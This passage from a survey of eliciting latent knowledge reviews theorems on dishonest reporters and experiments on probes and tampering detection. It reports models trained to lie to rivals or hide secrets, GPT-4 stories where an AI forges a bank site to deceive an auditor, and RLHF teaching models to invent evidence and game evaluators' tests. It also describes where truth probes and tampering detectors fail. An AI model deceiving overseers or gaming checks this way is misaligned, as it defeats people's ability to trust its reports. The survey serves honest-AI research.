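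The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person. If the evaluator were instead a team with AI assistants and extra cameras, the evaluation simulator would reproduce the team's conclusions, much like the more capable bad reporters that ARC used as counterexamples to proposals for better training data.

A small version of the vault illustrates the theorems. Let *Y* be whether the diamond is in the room and *T* whether somebody has tampered with the camera. The footage shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if somebody has tampered with the camera. The evaluator sees only the footage, while the agent can determine both *Y* and *T* from its observations. The table gives invented counts per 1,000 scenes for two possible training sets and for the period after training.

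| Scene | Evaluator and simulator | Honest agent | Clean training | Flawed training | After training |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diamond present, camera intact | Yes | Yes | 700 | 700 | 600 |
| Diamond gone, camera intact | No | No | 300 | 290 | 300 |
| Diamond gone, camera tampered with | Yes | No | 0 | 10 | 100 |

After training, the diamond is present in 600 of the 700 scenes whose footage shows one, so "yes" is the best guess the evaluator can make from the footage. Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, so its mistakes come only from what it can't see. They acknowledge that this assumption is too optimistic.

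### Mistakes during training

The first theorem (Theorem 5.1) shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable correct answer.

The proof follows from how training scores the agent. In the 10 hidden thefts, the agent can tell that the diamond is gone and that the evaluator will say "yes". Only "yes" earns a point, so the honest agent scores 990 and the simulator scores 1,000. A robustly capable agent gets the highest possible score, so it must answer "yes" in these cases. This answer is dishonest because the agent's best guess is that the diamond is gone.

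Mistakes that the agent cannot predict do less harm. Suppose the evaluator presses the wrong button in a random 2 percent of scenes. The honest agent can expect to match it 98 percent of the time, and no other agent can expect to do better. Even if the evaluator misjudged 40 percent of dimly lit scenes, honesty would still be the best policy as long as the agent could not tell which of those scenes were misleading. But if the agent could see that the evaluator nearly always misjudges dim scenes with a shadow from the left, it could learn to predict these mistakes. An agent that sees more detail can therefore predict more of the same evaluator's errors, which gives it more reason to be dishonest.

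The theorem is strict partly because it applies only to agents with the highest possible score, so a single learnable mistake is enough. Actual training rarely reaches an optimum, and a regularizer might outweigh a few wrong labels. The proof also covers only the training distributions. In the example, the agent must answer "yes" to the kind of hidden theft that occurred in training, but it might still honestly report other kinds of theft.

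### No mistakes during training

The second theorem (Theorem 5.2) applies to the clean training set. Suppose the evaluator never makes a mistake in training but does make one on some other distribution. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce the evaluation simulator. The proof has four steps:

1. Compare an agent whose goal is to give the true answer with one whose goal is to match the evaluator.
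2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same policies are best for both goals there. In the example, each agent scores 1,000.
3. An agent that competently pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it.
4. On the distribution where the evaluator makes a mistake, this agent repeats the mistake. In the example, it answers "yes" to all 100 hidden thefts.

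Friedl and colleagues treat this as a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training.

The reasoning is close to ARC's argument that the training data don't determine which of the two reporters is learned. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. This removes the need to identify the diamond in terms of atoms or cells, so the theorem covers an easier problem than ARC's narrow version.

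The theorem does not establish how much harm the simulator would do. The general lemma behind it requires the simulator to perform much worse than an honest agent on the new distribution, but the theorem assumes only that the evaluator makes some mistake there. If hidden thefts occurred in one scene in a million, the simulator would be almost as accurate as the honest agent. The vault's search for reassuring forecasts could make such thefts much more common, but that requires a further assumption about how people use the agent.

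### What indifference assumes

Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training may produce either one. Whether a strategy is indifferent therefore depends partly on what the developers know. Even if gradient descent has a strong inductive bias toward honesty, the strategy counts as indifferent until somebody can show this. The theorem is compatible with training that produces an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000.

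The theorem is narrower than the paper's summary, which is that no training based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. The proof also assumes indifference. Without that assumption the conclusion would not follow, because an algorithm might always choose the honest agent from among those that fit the data.

The theorem would therefore not apply if a regularizer, such as a penalty on complexity or computation time, reliably favored the direct translator, because the strategy would then not be indifferent. But developers would need to know that the penalty favors honesty, and ARC's counterexamples describe predictors for which such penalties favor the simulator instead. A preference for more capable agents does not help, because the honest agent and the simulator are equally capable in training.

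Friedl and colleagues do not propose a solution. Their suggestions for further work include using interpretability methods to provide feedback, so that training would depend on how an agent works and not only on its answers. This would avoid the limitation of behavioral feedback described in their summary, but developers would still have to recognize a computation that produces honest answers.

They also explain why economists' methods for eliciting private information are not enough. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the bidder already wants the object and the auctioneer gives it to the winner. In ELK, however, training shapes what the agent pursues, and the owner needs honest answers later, when she may have no way to reward them.

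### How the restrictions change the theorems

Neither the clear-question restriction nor the few-questions restriction rules out any condition of the second theorem. In the example, "Is the diamond in the room?" has a definite answer in all 1,000 scenes after training, and the evaluator still gets 100 of them wrong. Asking few questions doesn't help because the proof needs only one variable that the evaluator can be wrong about. Training on a single question might make an honest agent more likely, but that would be due to inductive bias, which the theorem does not address.

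If the owner can tell which scenes are checkable, restricting elicitation to those scenes removes the distribution on which the evaluator makes mistakes, so the second theorem no longer applies.

If restricting the training data to familiar scenes eliminates learnable mistakes, the first theorem no longer applies, and the most capable agents can then be honest. The second theorem still applies if the owner later uses the agent in unfamiliar scenes, so dishonesty remains possible.

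### Extending a safe method with its own answers

An older argument starts from the opposite assumption, that someone has found a method guaranteed to work slightly beyond the familiar cases. In *Implications of automated ontology identification* (February 2022), Alex Flint and co-authors argue that such a method could be applied repeatedly to its own results until it answered every case. If so, a guaranteed solution to even a very modest version of ELK would be as hard to find as one to a far more ambitious version.

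Their method starts with an easy set, a collection of cases that people can recognize and answer perfectly. For the SmartVault, this might be every plan that uses only one actuator. The method receives labeled examples from this set and a predictor whose internal calculations contain what it needs. It must then produce a reporter that meets two requirements:

- **Safety.** The reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
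- **Generalization.** The reporter answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

Suppose the first reporter approves some plans that use two actuators. The safety requirement guarantees that these answers are correct, so developers can add the plans to the easy set and repeat the process. A second reporter might then approve plans that use three actuators. If the vault has 20 actuators, the 19th reporter could approve plans that use all of them, although no person has judged a plan that uses more than one.

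Each round needs a suitable predictor. Flint and colleagues suggest that developers could keep finding new ones by recording other kinds of sensor data or by changing the prediction task, for example to predicting the bottom half of each video frame from the top half. They argue that if a suitable predictor exists whenever any cases remain unsolved, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly.

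This step needs a small correction. The process adds only cases whose answer is "yes", so the easy set may eventually contain every such case while some "no" cases remain outside it. The process would then stop, because no safe reporter could answer "yes" to anything new. But it would still answer every case correctly, because it answers "no" by default. The conclusion still holds if we assume that a suitable predictor exists whenever some "yes" cases remain outside the easy set.

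Flint and colleagues find this result implausible because people revise their concepts when they meet unfamiliar situations, and the revisions depend on what they value. For example, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local license. The organizers could easily adjust their categories in more than one reasonable way, and they chose according to their goals. A method that extended human concepts to every possible case would seem to need knowledge of human values, yet its training data would contain only answers to factual questions.

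They do not claim to have proved that such a method is impossible. They searched for a formal contradiction and did not find one.

### Whether the process would reach every case

A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* pointed out that a method can improve endlessly without gaining any interesting ability. Suppose a method can judge whether Hungarian essays are about astrology if they are simple and under 100,000 characters long. A trivial extension removes a blank space from the end of a longer essay and tries again. Each round covers essays one character longer, but even after infinitely many rounds the method has learned only to ignore trailing blank spaces.

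The reply in defense of the argument was that it might need to require each round to solve some percentage of the remaining cases. If each round solved 1 percent of them, fewer than 1 percent of the original cases would remain after 459 rounds. This repairs the argument but makes its starting assumption much stronger, so a method that could extend people's judgment by only a few cases would no longer lead to the implausible result.

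Small errors also accumulate. One commenter imagined a system with 20 on-off actuators, which has about a million possible states, half of them safe. If the process adds one safe state at a time and makes a mistake on average once in 1,024 additions, the chance of adding them all without a mistake is about 10⁻²²³. A realistic guarantee of 99 or 99.9 percent is therefore too weak for extending the set of safe states repeatedly, as an absolute guarantee would allow.

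The reply proposed training several reporters and accepting only the cases that all of them approve. If two reporters were each wrong in 1 percent of cases, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.01 percent. But reporters that learn from the same labels may make the same mistakes, as two human simulators of the same viewer would. Different sensors would help only against thefts that some of those sensors expose.

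### Whether easy cases contain enough information

Several commenters objected that the process seems to create information out of nothing. Someone who has already drawn every conclusion the labeled examples support cannot learn more by labeling new examples with those conclusions. The reply was that this is true, but the original examples might already contain enough information to answer every case. The repeated rounds would then be a slow way to work out what the examples imply, so the disagreement is about how much they imply.

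Another commenter suggested a more direct argument. It uses two settings that have the same labels on all the easy cases but different correct answers to some harder case. Those labels don't determine which setting applies, so a method that receives only them would have to answer "no" to the harder case to guarantee safety absolutely. The direct translator gives the right answers in one of these settings, and the human simulator does in the other.

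The reply was that, by this reasoning, a classifier could not learn to tell cats from dogs using labeled pictures either, since the pictures never completely determine what the labels mean. This does not convincingly defend the guarantee, because an image classifier is allowed occasional mistakes, while the method must never wrongly answer "yes". Guaranteeing that requires an assumption beyond the labels, such as that the intended concept is the simplest one to compute from the predictor's state. If developers had good grounds for such an assumption, they might not need to extend the method one case at a time.

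This objection gives a simpler reason for the suspicion that a guaranteed method is impossible, and the reason doesn't depend on human values or repeated extension. The objection also resembles the proof of Friedl and colleagues' second theorem, in which two goals agree throughout training but differ elsewhere.

### Knowing when to stop

The objection most relevant to the clear-question restriction is that the argument changes which cases it includes. Flint and colleagues first consider only questions with objective answers, but when they discuss the consequences, they consider situations so strange that people would have to revise the concept in the question. A commenter argued that the original definition excludes those situations. If the process covers only clear cases, reaching all of them would solve narrow elicitation without requiring the method to decide what "diamond" should mean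 in a strange new world.

This removes much of the argument's force, but the method must still recognize where the clear cases end. Flint and colleagues argue that this too requires knowledge of human values. One example used in the discussion to defend their argument is robotic surgery that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs work perfectly, but it will starve because it can't digest any food on Earth. Moving or rotating a dog doesn't harm it, and mirroring a diamond doesn't harm the diamond. A method that had never seen a mirrored animal would need some reason not to answer "yes" when asked whether the dog is healthy.

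A method could give no answer about cases unlike its training data, as one commenter suggested for the pilots. If everyone in the training data was either both licensed and experienced or neither, the method could give no answer about a pilot who was only one of the two. But every new case differs from the old ones in some respect. Even a diamond in a new position is unfamiliar, and a method that gave no answer about it would be useless.

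Still, the method does not have to stop at exactly the right place. The safety requirement allows it to answer "no" to a mirrored diamond as well as to a mirrored dog. The owner would then reject some good plans, but her diamond would stay safe. Another commenter similarly argued that planning needs only some plans with an unambiguously good result, not an answer for every arrangement of molecules. Stopping early probably takes less knowledge of human values than drawing the boundary exactly, though nobody in the discussion showed how to do it reliably.

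Stopping early also contradicts the assumption that a suitable predictor exists whenever any "yes" cases remain. Flint and colleagues would find a permanent limit surprising, but their definition allows one, because it requires the method to succeed only when the predictor already contains a suitable calculation. A method could therefore meet both of their requirements, extend the owner's judgment from one actuator to five, and then stop because no available predictor contained a suitable calculation for six.

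## Experiments with models trained to give false answers

Friedl and colleagues' second theorem shows that training on familiar scenes may produce a reporter that repeats the evaluator's mistakes, but not how often it will. Researchers can study this by training a model to give false answers in certain circumstances, training a reporter only where the model's answers are true, and then testing the reporter where they are false. Because the researchers know the correct answer in every case, they can score the reporter even on cases left out of its training.

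The reporter in most of these experiments is a linear probe, which multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means "true" and a low total means "false". The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and an exactly reversed ranking gives 0.

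### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" does. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 26 + 31 = 67 but not 57. Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of questions like this and fine-tuned eight models on each, producing 96 "quirky" models.

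A probe trained only on Alice's answers could learn either which answers are true or which answers the model is about to give. Both fit all of Alice's examples and differ only on Bob's, so this is a small-scale version of ARC's ambiguity.

Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions by difficulty, for instance by the size of the smaller number in a sum. In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success as

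share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where all three quantities are AUROCs. The floor belongs to a probe trained on Bob's own answers, and the ceiling to one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method scored 0.79 and so recovered about three quarters of the gap.

| Probe method | How it finds the direction for "true" | Share of gap recovered |
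|---|---|---:|
| Logistic regression | Fits weights that best predict the labels | 68% |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activations for false cases from those for true cases | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Does the same, but adjusts for how the activations vary | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Compares the activations after a "true" and a "false" answer to the same question | 75% |
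| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Applies the second method to such pairs | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Looks for scores that behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation | 54% |
| Contrastive representation clustering | Looks for the direction in which the pairs differ most | 54% |

When the test changed only the name and not the difficulty, the best method recovered 89 percent. The share tended to be higher when the underlying model was more capable.

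The last two methods in the table use labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true", so in principle they could learn from hard questions that nobody can answer. But they worked better when fitted only to easy questions. When Mallen and colleagues fitted them to all the questions, the share they recovered fell to 15 and 36 percent.

The results also depended on which layer was probed. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe was nearly as accurate on familiar questions as a probe on the best layer. A developer could apply this rule without knowing any answers to unfamiliar questions, although Mallen and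 colleagues adopted it partly because of the results on Bob's questions.

They also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. For each question, they collected the probe scores from every layer and measured how far this profile was from the usual one for Alice's easy questions. The distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95, although they fitted the detector without any false answers. The detector did worse on three sets of questions where the model answered Alice and Bob in much the same way, which suggests that it responded to the mistakes and not only to Bob's name.

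### A vault made of code

A few months earlier, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) had turned ARC's vault into a short computer program. The vault is a list that at first contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code that can change the list, and three measurements then report the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest object and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while the protector has rewritten the other two measurements so that they always indicate that the diamond is present.

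Whether the list still contains the diamond is a clear question, and the researchers can look up the answer. The detector has to do without it. Its training data consist of two parts:

- **Trusted examples.** The code is simple enough that the measurements never all indicate a diamond when there isn't one. There are 5,000 of these.
- **Untrusted examples.** The code may tamper with the measurements, and the detector gets no true labels. There are 20,000 of these. All three measurements indicate a diamond in half of them, and a fifth of that half are fakes.

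Roger and colleagues first trained a small model to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to make it separate the real diamonds from the fakes. They did the same with three other sets of examples.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the list? | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
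| Generated stories | Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transactions | The best technique beats the baselines but is far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a given condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | The best technique beats the baselines but stays well below a probe trained on the truth |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Its test results | No technique beats the baselines |

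On the diamond data, the best technique had an AUROC of 0.93. It trained a probe on examples where the measurements disagree, which probably means that somebody tried to tamper with them and failed. The probe can learn from these examples what tampering looks like inside the model, then recognize it when all the measurements agree. A second probe, which scored 0.91, learned to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes would look stranger than real diamonds.

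Roger and colleagues describe these scores inconsistently, writing in one place that no technique comes close to a probe trained on the truth and in another that four do. They are also cautious about why one technique worked. It scored 0.89, but a simplified version that left out part of its rationale scored 0.90.

The results on the stories show a risk of training only on familiar data. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and in some of them the AI forges a bank website or deceives the auditor instead of making money. Probes trained only on the simple, trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate faked successes above real ones. Some feature that indicated success in the trusted stories was more common in the deceptive ones.

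A clear question does not guarantee that a technique will work. Whether a program is correct is about as clear as whether a list contains a diamond, and in both cases the detector has only one question to answer. The clear-question and few-questions restrictions therefore apply equally to both, yet several techniques worked on the vault data and none worked on the program data. This was partly because the model was poor at predicting test results, and ARC counts a case as a counterexample only if the model knows the answer. But a probe trained on the truth did much better than any of the techniques, so the model had some knowledge that they failed to extract. Roger and colleagues suggest they failed because the program data, unlike the vault data, contain no failed tampering to learn from.

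They nevertheless expect that reliable detection of tampering would solve the narrow version of ELK in nearly all average cases, as long as people could measure the outcome well if nobody interfered. Their experiments leave out an important part of ARC's story, the search for plans that look good. On the diamond data, they set a threshold intended to let through 5 percent of the fakes, and the best probe let through 3.8 percent, which would be 76 out of 2,000. An AI that searched for plans the detector accepts might find plans like those 76 much more often.

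### Probes that work only on familiar cases

Later researchers have repeatedly found probes that are almost perfect on the kind of statement they were trained on but fail on another. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), most pairs of probes trained on different tasks pointed in quite different directions, and a probe worked on a new task only if its direction was similar to that of a probe trained on the new task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers that were trained on statements without the word "not" recognized which of those were true but ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, while probes on middle layers worked on both kinds.

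The few-questions restriction offers some protection here, because an owner who asks only about her diamond does not need a probe that also works for arithmetic or geography. But the circumstances can change while the question stays the same, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can then fail badly.

In Jayabahu's game, a model reads a secret bit (0 or 1) in its prompt. It should tell the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

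| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With an ally, the truth and the required answer are identical, so a probe trained on the labels could learn either. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe whose AUROC for the truth is *a* has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the required answer. A probe that follows the required answer resembles a human simulator, because a rival who trusted the model would believe that answer.

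Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with rewards from the game until it lied to the rival every time. At the model's final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies ranked the truth almost perfectly backwards when a rival asked, with an average AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the truth.

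The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison is not entirely fair. More importantly for ELK, it was trained with true labels for conversations in which the model lied, whereas the vault's owner has no such labels for hidden thefts.

Tests on familiar cases would not have revealed the problem. In a related experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on conversations with allies under different instructions. Neither made a mistake on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. The second theorem describes this situation, except that here ordinary training produced both probes.

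Probes trained on allies sometimes work. In two models that learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, these probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Even in the models where the final-layer probe gave reversed answers, a probe on an earlier layer could get every answer right, much as Mallen and colleagues found.

That remedy may depend on the model having read the answer in its prompt. In a harder version, the model has to infer the bit by comparing two queues of, say, 74 and 21 items, and the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation could still recover the bit from the deeper layers. But in a repeat of the experiment, probes trained only on allies scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer Jayabahu sampled, so choosing a different layer would not have helped. This version is closer to the vault, where the predictor has to infer the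 theft, but it is weaker evidence because the model lied to rivals only 54.5 percent of the time and answered allies correctly only 73.3 percent of the time. Jayabahu tried and failed three times to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit.

It is also unclear whether the model used the information the successful probe found. When Jayabahu pushed Gemma's activations in the direction this probe associated with truth, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. The probe may have found only a leftover copy of the prompt, which would not count as knowledge in ARC's sense.

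### Models that keep a secret

Other researchers train models to conceal a fact instead of stating a false one. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) adds two more kinds of secret. One model follows an encoded instruction that it won't reveal. Another gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

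A smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. It did best when the researchers wrote the beginning of the audited model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let that model finish the sentence. With this help, the auditor guessed the instruction and the gender more than 90 percent of the time. Information from the activations also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, in which case the secret may not appear in the activations at all.

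The vault is an easier case on this point because the predictor needs the information about the theft to forecast the footage. But having a model finish a sentence reveals hidden knowledge only if the model can already express that knowledge in words. A predictor that has learned about transistors from camera footage may not be able to.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something much closer to ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The researchers trained it on questions whose answers they could get from the text, such as whether a review is positive, what instructions the other model received, or which words came before or after a passage. They then tested it on models with secrets, which it had not encountered in training.

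| Secret | Activation oracle | Best earlier method that reads activations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% |
| Secret word | 21% | 4% |

The secret word did not appear in the text that the other model had read or written, and the model's reply in these tests was uninformative, so someone who saw only that text could not have named the word. When the oracle named it, it was therefore not just imitating such a reader, which is encouraging for ELK. However, the oracle failed to name the word about four times out of five. The tests also differ from the case of a viewer who is convinced that a stolen diamond is safe, because a reader who does not know the secret has no convincing false answer for the oracle to imitate.

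Training took about 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, so a reporter of this kind could meet ARC's demand for little extra computation. More varied training questions also helped, and the oracle did best after training on the full mixture in 10 of 12 comparisons. This counts against the few-questions restriction as a way to train, since a developer who wants only one answer may still get a better reporter by teaching it to answer many questions. The quality of those questions also matters. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the standard conversations and with the task of predicting nearby words, and proposes better conversations and the use of activations from several layers at once.

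### A planted mistake and a learned belief

In all these experiments, researchers planted the falsehood or the secret. Bob's addition error takes one sentence to describe, and a lie to a rival only flips a single bit. A human simulator is more complex, so a penalty on complexity might exclude it more easily than Bob's rule. But fine-tuning adds the planted mistake to a model that can already produce the right answer, which may leave the truth unusually easy to find.

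There is some evidence that results depend on how the behavior is trained into the model. Mallen and colleagues usually trained only a small set of added weights. When they retrained all the weights instead, the share of the gap that their best method recovered fell from 76 to 69 percent. Cywiński and colleagues noticed a larger effect in an early draft of their work on secrets. They had trained the model on little besides its secret word, which left such strong traces in its activations that methods for reading them seemed unrealistically good. After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, hardly any method could find the word when the model refused to answer. They expect that secrets that arise in ordinary training may be even harder to find.

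The successes give some evidence about how long the translation needs to be, which ARC's argument about complexity left open. A linear probe has one weight for each activation it reads, a few thousand in models of this size. Where such a probe works, the translation of a concept is very short, much shorter than a description of how a person thinks. In at least some real networks, then, translating some familiar facts does not require a large dictionary.

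But these models learned from human writing, and people write about the facts in question. Roger and colleagues point out that no human text pairs "Is there a diamond?" with an answer that took superhuman understanding to find. They therefore expect that a very capable model, if asked directly, would report what humans think about the diamond. This is why they trained their models to predict measurements, although people could still understand everything in their vault.

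Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, comes closer to a learned model of human belief. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. The failure was worse in chat models than in their base models, so the training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to have moved sycophancy further from the other kinds of untruth. Nobody planted this difference for the experiment, which is some reason to think planted mistakes make the problem look easier than it is.

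A probe trained on all the kinds of lies together did well on each kind, so the models contained a direction that also covered sycophancy. The researchers needed correctly labeled examples of sycophantic lies to find it. People can label such lies when a model flatters them about something they can check, but not when it agrees with a belief that nobody knows to be false.

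## Experiments on learning from supervisors who can be wrong

A model can learn to give false answers even if nobody plants them, because the people who teach it make mistakes. In the vault example, viewers might mislabel some hidden thefts, so that a reporter has to answer "yes" in those scenes to match its labels. Training might also produce a human simulator even if viewers label every training scene correctly.

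ARC's argument assumes perfect labels and concerns whether a model trained on them would still follow human belief. Most experiments with fallible supervisors test only whether models copy errors in their labels, which does not show what they would do after training on correct ones.

### A small model as the supervisor

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They followed three steps:

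1. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, then used it to label new examples. Some of these labels were wrong.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do the task.

They then calculated

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

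where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling belongs to the model from the third step. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. In chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 percent when student and supervisor were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. The results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10 percent.

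Burns and colleagues improved some of these results with two methods. On the language questions, they added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. In chess, they got better results by training a series of models, each slightly larger than the one that labeled its data. Neither method worked on every task.

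### How much the students copied

The students did copy some errors. Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor answers 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70 percent. A student that agrees on 80 percent must share the supervisor's mistake on at least 10 percent of the questions.

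Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and experiments, and warns against training the stronger model for too long.

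Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, possibly only because a small language model's mistakes are hard for a large one to predict. When Burns and colleagues replaced those mistakes with random ones, students became much more accurate than their labels, but students hardly improved on a supervisor built to give answers they could easily reproduce. Friedl and colleagues' first theorem likewise depends on whether an agent can predict the evaluator's mistakes.

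In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's answer with every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor's label just by repeating the stated opinion.

| Training method | Gap recovered in the original tasks | Gap recovered when the question includes the supervisor's answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | About 20% | 0.2% |
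| With the confidence term | About 80% | 4.6% |

The vault's reporter may be closer to this extreme case than to the original tasks, because a predictor that forecasts footage of people may already contain a model of how they think. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their main results may be too optimistic because future models will probably predict people well.

But even the extreme case tests only whether students copy errors, because the supervisor was sometimes wrong in training and the student got a lower loss by repeating its mistakes. Testing ARC's argument would require training the student only on questions the supervisor got right, then testing it on questions the supervisor got wrong.

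The larger models had probably read human discussions of many of the questions. To avoid this problem, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to supervise models that had learned from pictures without any labels. Those models recovered 58 and 42 percent of the gap, so a weak supervisor can sometimes bring out knowledge that a model has never seen anyone express.

### Correct labels on easy questions

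The baseline strategy for the vault trains on easy scenes with correct labels. The closest equivalent in these experiments is easy-to-hard training, in which a model is trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles rated for difficulty based on human results. When they trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff of 1300 or lower, the models did no better on puzzles rated above 2000 than they had without any training, and sometimes did slightly worse. Training only on easy examples can therefore be a disadvantage even when every label is right.

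Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, got better results with questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured how much of the improvement from training on hard questions a model could get from easy ones:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. The share was usually between 70 and 100 percent, even though some models were given as few as eight or ten examples. It fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, the share was 74 percent when a model was given eighth-grade questions and 57 percent when it was given third-grade ones.

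Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones if people label the easy ones more reliably. In one comparison, a model did better on college questions after training on easy data with 10 percent wrong labels than after training on hard data with 20 percent. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) extends the idea by training an evaluator on easy problems and using it to select or reward another model's solutions to hard ones.

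These results count against a human simulator that learned to answer as a third grader would, because such a model would not do well on college physics. They don't rule out one that answers as a well-informed expert would, because experts knew the answers to all the test questions. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions nobody can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific problems.

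The tests also do not include cases where the truth conflicts with a convincing false belief. A model that fails a hard chess puzzle may not know the best move, whereas ARC's counterexample requires a model that knows the right answer.

### Feedback that makes wrong answers convincing

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This may reward the chatbot for making wrong answers look right.

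Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long texts and on programming problems. They hired people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, giving them 3 minutes per question or 10 per program. For the questions, they used two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

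| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers people accepted |
|---|---:|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | Up 18.3 points |

The answers were correct hardly more often than before. The model had learned to support wrong choices with selected or invented evidence and to write less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

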